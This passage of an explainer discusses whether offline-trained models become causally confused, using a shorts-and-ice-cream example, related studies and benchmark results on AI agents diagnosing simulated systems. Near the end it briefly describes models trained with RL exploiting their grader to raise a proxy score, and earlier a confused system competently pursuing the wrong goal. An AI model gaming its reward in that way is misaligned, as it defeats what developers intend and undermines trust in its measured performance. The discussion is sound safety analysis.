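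AI looks likely to reach the coding threshold within the window. All three August medians fall within it, as does the uplift model's date when the model starts from METR's low measurements. The coding threshold is well short of AGI, though, because a company could do without human programmers and still need people to decide what to build.

How close AI was to AGI limited to work on a computer depends on how much unevenness the definition allows. The business professor Ethan Mollick uses a fairly lenient definition, which requires an AI to be as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do on a computer. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) concludes that the newest models "almost" meet it, with important gaps that are harder to describe than simple errors. Someone who accepts that standard could reasonably declare AGI before the window opens in mid-2027.

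The standard in OpenAI's charter is higher, since it requires systems to outperform people autonomously at most economically valuable work. An agent that matches professionals on 41% of freelance projects does not meet this standard, though another year or two of similar progress might bring agents close to it for digital work.

It is harder to predict when AI will match a well-educated adult's full range of abilities. Skill at proving theorems can't make up for weaknesses elsewhere, and judgement is one of those weaknesses. If skills learned on checkable problems carry over to judgement, or companies find good ways to train it, this kind of AGI could come early in the window. Otherwise, models could keep setting records for years without reaching it.

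On the present evidence, machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people are much further off. Neither the time horizon nor the Remote Labor Index tests physical work. Such machines could arrive by 2032 if automated research speeds up robotics as much as it may be speeding up AI, but nobody has yet measured such an effect.

AI counts as transformative if it changes the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution, and that change has hardly begun. Even if AI can do most white-collar work by 2028, companies would have about four years left in the projected period to build enough computing capacity, reorganise around AI and move into physical production.

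## What the projection does in the argument about causal confusion

Kirk and Krueger brought up the projection because they suspected a flaw in the models it relied on. They argued that empirical risk minimisation (ERM) favours any correlation that lowers the loss, so these models would end up causally confused. In their view, more data would not fix the confusion, and it would do damage once people let the models act.

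### Shorts, ice cream and sunshine

In their example, someone tends to wear shorts and buy ice cream when it is sunny, and a model sees the clothes and the purchases but not the weather. On days with shorts, the person buys ice cream 90% of the time if the sun is out and 25% of the time if it isn't. The model can't tell these days apart, so it gets the lowest loss by predicting the average:

$$P(\text{ice cream}\mid\text{shorts})=0.9\,s+0.25\,(1-s)$$

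Here *s* is the share of sunny days. If the sun shone on 80% of the training days, the model learns to predict 77%. In a place where only 20% of days are sunny, the true figure is 38%. If the model predicts 77% there, its average loss is 1.01 nats, which is worse than the 0.69 it would get by always answering 50%.

More days from the sunny place would only make the model's estimate of 77% more precise. Adding days from the dull place doesn't solve the problem either. If half the training data come from each place, the model learns 57.5%, which is wrong in both. The model needs either training data with the same share of sunny days as the place where people will use it, or a label showing where each day's data came from. Kirk and Krueger concluded that without such labels, no amount of diverse data would keep ERM from producing a confused model.

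The formula assumes that people wear shorts equally often in sun and cloud. This keeps the arithmetic simple, but it removes the link between shorts and sun that makes acting on the prediction fail. Suppose instead that half of all days are sunny, that a person wears shorts on 80% of sunny days and 20% of cloudy ones, and that shorts have no effect on the appetite for ice cream. The sun is then out on 80% of the days with shorts and 20% of the days without, so the model correctly puts the chance of a purchase at 77% on days with shorts and 38% on days without. An ice cream seller who sees this difference might hand out free shorts and expect sales to rise. But free shorts don't change the weather, so the person would still buy ice cream on 57.5% of days.

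Statisticians write the chance that a person buys ice cream when someone makes them wear shorts as *P*(ice cream | do(shorts)). Here it is 57.5%, while *P*(ice cream | shorts), the chance among people who happen to be wearing shorts, is 77%. Pretraining rewards a model for getting the 77% right, but choosing an action requires the 57.5%.

### From prediction to action

The rest of the argument applies this to large models:

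1. They learn from fixed data with a simple loss. Much of what caused the data is missing from it, so the loss can't reach zero, and misleading correlations help to lower it.
2. Companies then use the models to act as well as to predict.
3. The models' own actions create situations that were not in the training data, where the old correlations may break.
4. A confused model then fails, either by acting incompetently or by competently pursuing the wrong thing.

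Language models have their own version of the problem. The people who wrote the training text usually knew more than the model does, so in training it makes sense to treat earlier sentences as evidence of what the writer knew. When the model continues its own text, it may treat its own mistake as evidence too and build on it. In 2021 Pedro Ortega and colleagues proposed training models to treat their earlier outputs as actions instead of evidence, but their method needs an expert available during training, so a fixed data set isn't enough.

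As another example, Kirk and Krueger asked OpenAI's DALL-E 2 for a green stop sign in a field of red flowers. The sign came out red in 8 of 10 pictures, possibly because stop signs in the training images were almost always red. A commenter blamed the component that matches pictures to captions, saying it had rarely been trained to distinguish between two captions this similar, and expected a small change in its training to fix the problem. If the commenter is right, the example shows a model relying on a misleading correlation but gives little evidence about whether the flaw is fundamental.

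Many researchers expected scaling to produce highly competent systems that understand human concepts and reason with them. Kirk and Krueger thought causal confusion was likely to prevent the reasoning, somewhat less likely to prevent the understanding, and even less likely to prevent the competence. They saw it as a safety problem because it could leave a system competent but pursuing the wrong thing. For example, a system meant to sell ice cream could mistake correlation for cause and become very good at getting people to wear shorts.

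### Why the projection matters to the argument, and how the argument threatens it

The projection makes causal confusion an urgent problem, because if scaled-up models might become AGI within ten years, any deep flaw in them would affect the most consequential systems anyone was likely to build. Much of the safety research in 2022 was on language models, and its value depended partly on whether AGI would resemble them.

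But causal confusion could also undermine the projection. If offline training can't produce a model that copes with new situations, scaling up that training may never lead to AGI, and forecasts that extend the scaling trends lose their basis. Kirk and Krueger don't contradict themselves here, because they did not endorse the projection. Their argument gives people who believe the projection a reason to worry about causal confusion and, if the confusion is bad enough, a reason to believe the projection less.

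How much danger follows depends on how severe the confusion is:

| Severity of the confusion | Effect on the projection | Danger from confused models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scaling or minor fixes remove it | None | Small |
| Models are highly competent but wrong about some causes that matter | Small, or some delay | Greatest |
| Models fail in most new situations | AGI doesn't come from scaling | Limited, because people can't rely on the models for much |

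One commenter objected that causal confusion was mostly a problem of ability and so had little relevance to superintelligence. One of the two replied that this was close to their point, since scaled-up offline training might produce confused models that nobody would call AGI, while a real AGI would almost by definition not be confused. That reply leaves the challenge to the forecast intact but removes much of the safety concern, which is strongest in the middle row of the table. It also relies on a demanding definition of AGI. Under a looser one, a system could do most jobs as well as professionals and still be wrong about cause and effect in some of them.

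The reasoning about training doesn't depend on dates or on AGI, so it holds even if the projection is false. In one of Kirk and Krueger's examples, which involves no powerful AI, a bank predicts that an applicant will probably default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They also expected companies to deploy models widely despite such flaws, as companies already had despite adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool a model).

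The case for prioritizing the problem is less secure and depends on how the projection fails. If AGI comes from the same methods but in 2045, the flaw matters just as much, and researchers have longer to fix it. If AGI comes on time but from models that learn largely by acting, the argument about offline training no longer applies to the systems that matter most, and safety research on the models of 2022 may not carry over to them. If causal confusion itself prevents scaling from producing AGI, Kirk and Krueger were right about the flaw, but the systems in which it would have been most dangerous are never built.

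### Can text teach a model about causes?

The main objection in the discussion was that people write about causes all the time. A model that reads enough learns that the moon causes tides and that correlation is not causation, and it could work out from this what happens when it starts to act. The objector added that people also learn most of their science from books rather than from controlled trials.

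One of the two agreed that imitating such writing would take some causal reasoning, but doubted that a reasonable amount of scaling would make it robust. They were more sceptical that a model's own internal reasoning would use what it had learned to state. A model could explain correctly that shorts don't sell ice cream and still rely on the 77% when choosing what to do. The objector pointed to GPT-3's success on mathematical word problems as a sign of robust reasoning, and the reply was that doing well on one set of problems is different from being able to do mathematics. The objector turned out to be right about mathematics, though the models that now prove major theorems have also had a great deal of RL.

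Another reader argued that people have an advantage over language models because babies experiment constantly by dropping things and testing their parents' limits. The objector replied that this mostly teaches them basic physics. Statistical relationships among three or more variables, such as sun, shorts and ice cream, mislead most people who haven't studied them, and scholars took centuries to work out the modern account of causality.

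### Can a model infer the missing sunshine?

A commenter argued that a neural network can discover variables that nobody recorded, such as a common cause of shorts, sunscreen and ice cream. The reply was that a model can generate candidates for such variables, but identifying the right one takes labels or experiments.

The commenter's point about prediction is stronger than that reply suggests. The original argument treats each day separately, but a language model processes a long stretch of text from one source. Suppose the training data come equally from the sunny place and the dull one, and each record covers many days. If the person bought ice cream on 8 of the last 10 days when they wore shorts, the record is about 39 times as likely to come from the sunny place as from the dull one. The lowest-loss prediction for the next day they wear shorts is 76%, close to the true 77%. ERM favors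 models that make this inference, so diverse data can help even without labels if the context contains enough clues.

The seller can't use the same inference to decide whether to hand out shorts, because a model can correctly infer that it is in a sunny place without being able to predict whether shorts affect sales there.

Another commenter argued that larger models compress their data better, and that better compression should favour the true causes over shallow patterns. Whether it does depends on how varied the data are. Describing how shorts and ice cream go together in one place takes three numbers: the share of days with both, with only shorts, and with only ice cream. A description that includes sunshine as a hidden cause takes five, so it is longer. For 100 places with different climates, separate descriptions without sunshine take 300 numbers. The description with sunshine takes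 104: four for the effects of the weather on shorts and ice cream, and one per place for how often it is sunny. Compression therefore favours the hidden cause once the data cover many places and the model can tell them apart.

Even then, a model might keep the misleading correlation alongside the causal account, because the correlation still improves predictions when the weather is unknown. A third commenter expected this and thought it harmless, since people also know of many correlations without being sure which are causal. But it is harmless only if the model uses the causal account when it acts.

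### Can fine-tuning repair the confusion?

Kirk and Krueger considered this the most important and most uncertain question. A reader suggested that a confused model would fail at the start of fine-tuning and then correct itself. Kirk and Krueger replied that the outcome depends on the kind of fine-tuning. If developers continue training with the same objective on data from the dull place, the model's prediction will move from 77% to 38%, and it will do well until the climate changes again. It will have learned a new correlation without learning that shorts have no effect.

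Evidence from image classifiers was mixed. One commenter cited a study which found that networks had often already learned the right features, and that retraining only the last layer was enough to make them use those features. Another pointed out that empirical risk minimization can produce a classifier that relies on a misleading correlation even when the training data contain counterexamples. A standard test uses pictures of land birds and water birds whose backgrounds usually, but not always, match the type of bird.

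### Learning to experiment from a fixed data set

A year after the 2022 argument, *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tested what a model can learn about causes without acting during training. Its small worlds had five variables, A to E, some of which affected others. In each episode an expert program set each variable in turn to see what changed, and then chose the action that would most increase a given variable. A network learned only by imitating records of the expert.

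The training data covered 1,277 possible causal structures, and D never affected E in any of them, even indirectly. In the test, the network had to act in new worlds where E depended most strongly on D. It experimented, found the link and earned nearly the best possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's more closely than they matched simpler rules, such as picking the variable most correlated with the target.

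Networks that could only observe at test time did far worse than those that could intervene. Generalisation also depended on variety in training. The network still generalised to some extent after training on 428 causal structures, but poorly after training on 195.

Lampinen and colleagues also studied data in which the causes were impossible to separate. The rewarded object always differed from the others in colour, shape and texture at once, so the networks could not tell from the rewards which property mattered. Networks that also learned to predict a written explanation, such as one mentioning shape, went on to choose by shape when the test separated the three properties. The researchers then gave the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model four worked examples of a similar game in words. The model could extend the strategy to a property that had never been the right answer in the examples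 only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

These results expose a gap in the 2022 argument. The offline data in Kirk and Krueger's example are purely observational, but offline data can contain experiments. Web text includes scientific papers and accounts of debugging, in which someone changed one thing and reported what happened. These accounts are experimental data even though the model that reads them didn't run the experiments.

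The evidence comes only from small, simple worlds, and the expert's records showed exactly the strategy the network needed. Lampinen and colleagues expected models that also learn by acting to develop more robust strategies, but they warned that confounding, where an unseen factor affects both a supposed cause and its effect, remains a challenge even for human scientists. A model that has learned how to experiment must also be allowed to do so, and tests that are safe in a game may not be safe in a hospital or a power grid.

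### What robust behaviour requires

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent which makes near-optimal decisions under a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. Perfect decisions are enough to recover the exact causal model, and when decisions fall slightly short, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to the shortfall.

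The ice cream example shows roughly how the proof works. Suppose an agent bets every day on whether a person will buy ice cream. An experimenter controls the weather, makes it sunny with probability *q*, and tells the agent *q*. The chance of a purchase is 0.25 + 0.65*q*, so a perfect agent switches its bet from no to yes when *q* passes about 0.385. From this switching point, the experimenter can learn something about how strongly the sun affects purchases. If the experimenter keeps *q* at that point and makes everyone wear shorts, a perfect agent is still indifferent between the two bets, which shows that shorts have no effect. With enough such tests, the experimenter can reconstruct all the causal relationships that matter to the bet.

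The theorem partly supports Kirk and Krueger, because it implies that a model that remains badly confused about causes relevant to its task must do badly under some change. It also supports the reply that a truly general AI would not be confused. But it doesn't show that ordinary training can produce a model without this confusion. Richens and Everitt state that an agent can't learn a causal model if its training data are consistent with several different ones. For example, a table of how often shorts and ice cream occur together fits equally well whether shorts lead to ice cream or the reverse.

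The proof is also limited to decisions that don't affect the environment, such as classifying an image or betting on a purchase. Kirk and Krueger were most worried about decisions that do affect it. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to those decisions, because they made the restriction mainly to simplify the proofs.

### Brake lights and bigger networks

Kirk and Krueger asked whether models become less confused with scale. *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning* (Yue, Salia and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct measurement. Behaviour cloning trains a model offline to copy recorded human actions. In its classic failure, a model learning to drive may learn to brake because the brake light is on, since the light stays on while the human driver brakes for an obstacle.

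They first built a tiny version of this problem, with one input for the obstacle, one for the light and three of random noise. The score compared how likely the network was to brake in two cases that separate the cause from its companion:

$$c=\ln p(\text{brake}\mid\text{obstacle, no light})-\ln p(\text{brake}\mid\text{light, no obstacle})$$

A network without non-linear layers made no progress, even though it could represent the correct rule. The networks with non-linear layers all came close to the correct rule, and deeper ones learned it faster. This fits the commenters' hope that training itself can favour true causes, at least in some networks.

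The larger experiment used about 7,000 hours of people playing 3D video games. The models had 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters and trained on between 6% and 100% of the recordings. Each received the screen image and the player's previous actions as input. A model can do fairly well by repeating the last action, since players usually hold a key down for many frames. To test how much each model relied on the screen, the researchers replaced some frames with frames from other scenes of the same game, left the record of actions unchanged, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. A bigger change meant that the model relied more on the screen.

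This score generally rose with model size and data, except on the smallest data set, of about 30 million frames. The score also kept rising after a model had begun to overfit, so greater reliance on the screen did not always mean better predictions on new recordings. Performance in two simple test games improved less regularly than the score. In a shooting game, the four models scored 24, 21, 28 and 37 from smallest to largest, and in a hovercraft race the 300-million-parameter model was as fast as the largest.

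The study is good evidence that scaling offline training can reduce one common kind of causal confusion. But Kirk and Krueger's argument is about causes the model can't see, whereas the obstacle in the toy problem is visible and what a player reacts to is usually on the screen. More data can teach a network to look at the obstacle instead of the light, but if the records leave out the weather, more of them still won't include the sun. The score also measures only how much the model uses the images, so a model that reacted to the wrong part of the screen could still score well.

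### Causal inference in language models

Tests with written questions are hard to interpret because a model may recognise the right answer from the wording. *CausalFlip* (2026) argues that models can often score well on traditional reasoning benchmarks in this way. It splits pairs of similar questions between the training and test sets, so that a model that relies on resemblance tends to choose the wrong answer. *METER* (2026) tests whether models can reason about causes from a passage of text, after filtering out questions they can answer without the passage. It finds that irrelevant details distract models when they look for causal relationships, and that their answers to harder questions often don't stick to the passage.

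Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *ACED*, came closer to the situation that worried Kirk and Krueger. They put AI agents in charge of simulated systems, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, whose output had dropped for a hidden reason. An agent could record how the system was running, change any of about 25 controls, and analyse the results, but was limited to 15 experiments. The controls had realistic names but random effects, so knowledge from training text helped little. An agent passed if its repair achieved at least 90% of the best possible improvement and it explained the cause well enough.

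GPT-6 Astra passed in 43% of the simulated systems, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Every open-weight model, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed in under 4%. The share of repairs that worked, with or without a correct explanation, varied greatly with the kind of trap:

| What made the system misleading | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Something correlated with the outcome looked like its cause | 61% | 61% | 53% |
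| The correlation pointed in the wrong direction | 56% | 39% | 38% |
| The records left out some cases | 56% | 50% | 58% |
| One control improved the reported result but not the real one | 78% | 72% | 72% |
| Two independent causes each needed a repair | 6% | 0% | 2% |
| A treatment helped one group and harmed another | 6% | 0% | 0% |

The figures for the two GPT models come from only 18 attempts at each kind of trap, so small differences mean little. But the agents were much better at recognizing a misleading correlation than at finding two repairs at once. The GPT-6 models tested a control that mattered, and in the helpful direction, about 90% of the time. Their failed answers most often lacked a second control or the right dose. Claude Opus 5.5 tested a control that mattered in the helpful direction only 44% of the time, and misleading correlations may explain part of that.

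Some of the difficulty had nothing to do with causes. The agents could normally see only their latest result and their own notes, and giving GPT-6 Astra the full history raised its pass rate from 41% in its first run to 56%. On a separate set of questions that already specified what to compare, nine of 17 models reached at least 96% in their best setup. A simple program that ranked the controls by their correlation with the outcome and then tested them repaired 51% of the systems, close to GPT-6 Astra's 53%. Starting from correlations is therefore not a serious handicap if an agent then tests them, as the leading models usually do. Chen and colleagues did not test Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, which might do better.

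### Is most training still offline?

The premise was accurate in 2022, but it has weakened as companies have scaled up RL. Many models now learn by running commands and observing the results, a kind of experience the ice cream seller's model lacked. If that model had handed out shorts on 100 days and predicted 77 purchases, it would typically have observed about 58, a gap too large to attribute to chance.

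RL's share of compute matters less than which causes the model can test. Kirk and Krueger feared that learning online in the real world would be slow, and dangerous if an action did disastrous harm before the model could adjust. Training in software largely avoids both problems, since a developer can run many copies at once and undo most mistakes. But it mainly teaches a model what happens in software. A coding agent can test thousands of changes to a program but gets far less practice at testing whether a medical treatment works or how a market will respond, so what it knows about those causes still comes mostly from text.

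RL can also create causal confusion, because the model learns what raises its score, and the score is only a proxy for what the developer wants. From the developer's point of view, a model that exploits its grader has made the same mistake as the seller, because it has found a reliable way to increase something that used to be correlated with success.

Kirk and Krueger predicted that a model might suddenly become much more capable if fine-tuning removed its causal confusion. The speed-up that came with RL in 2024 probably wasn't mainly due to better causal understanding, because the gains were largest in mathematics, where there are no hidden causes to confuse a model. A more direct test would be to give the same hidden-cause problems to a leading model before and after RL. Chen and colleagues tested only finished models, so their results can't show how much of the agents' skill at experimenting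 came from pretraining.
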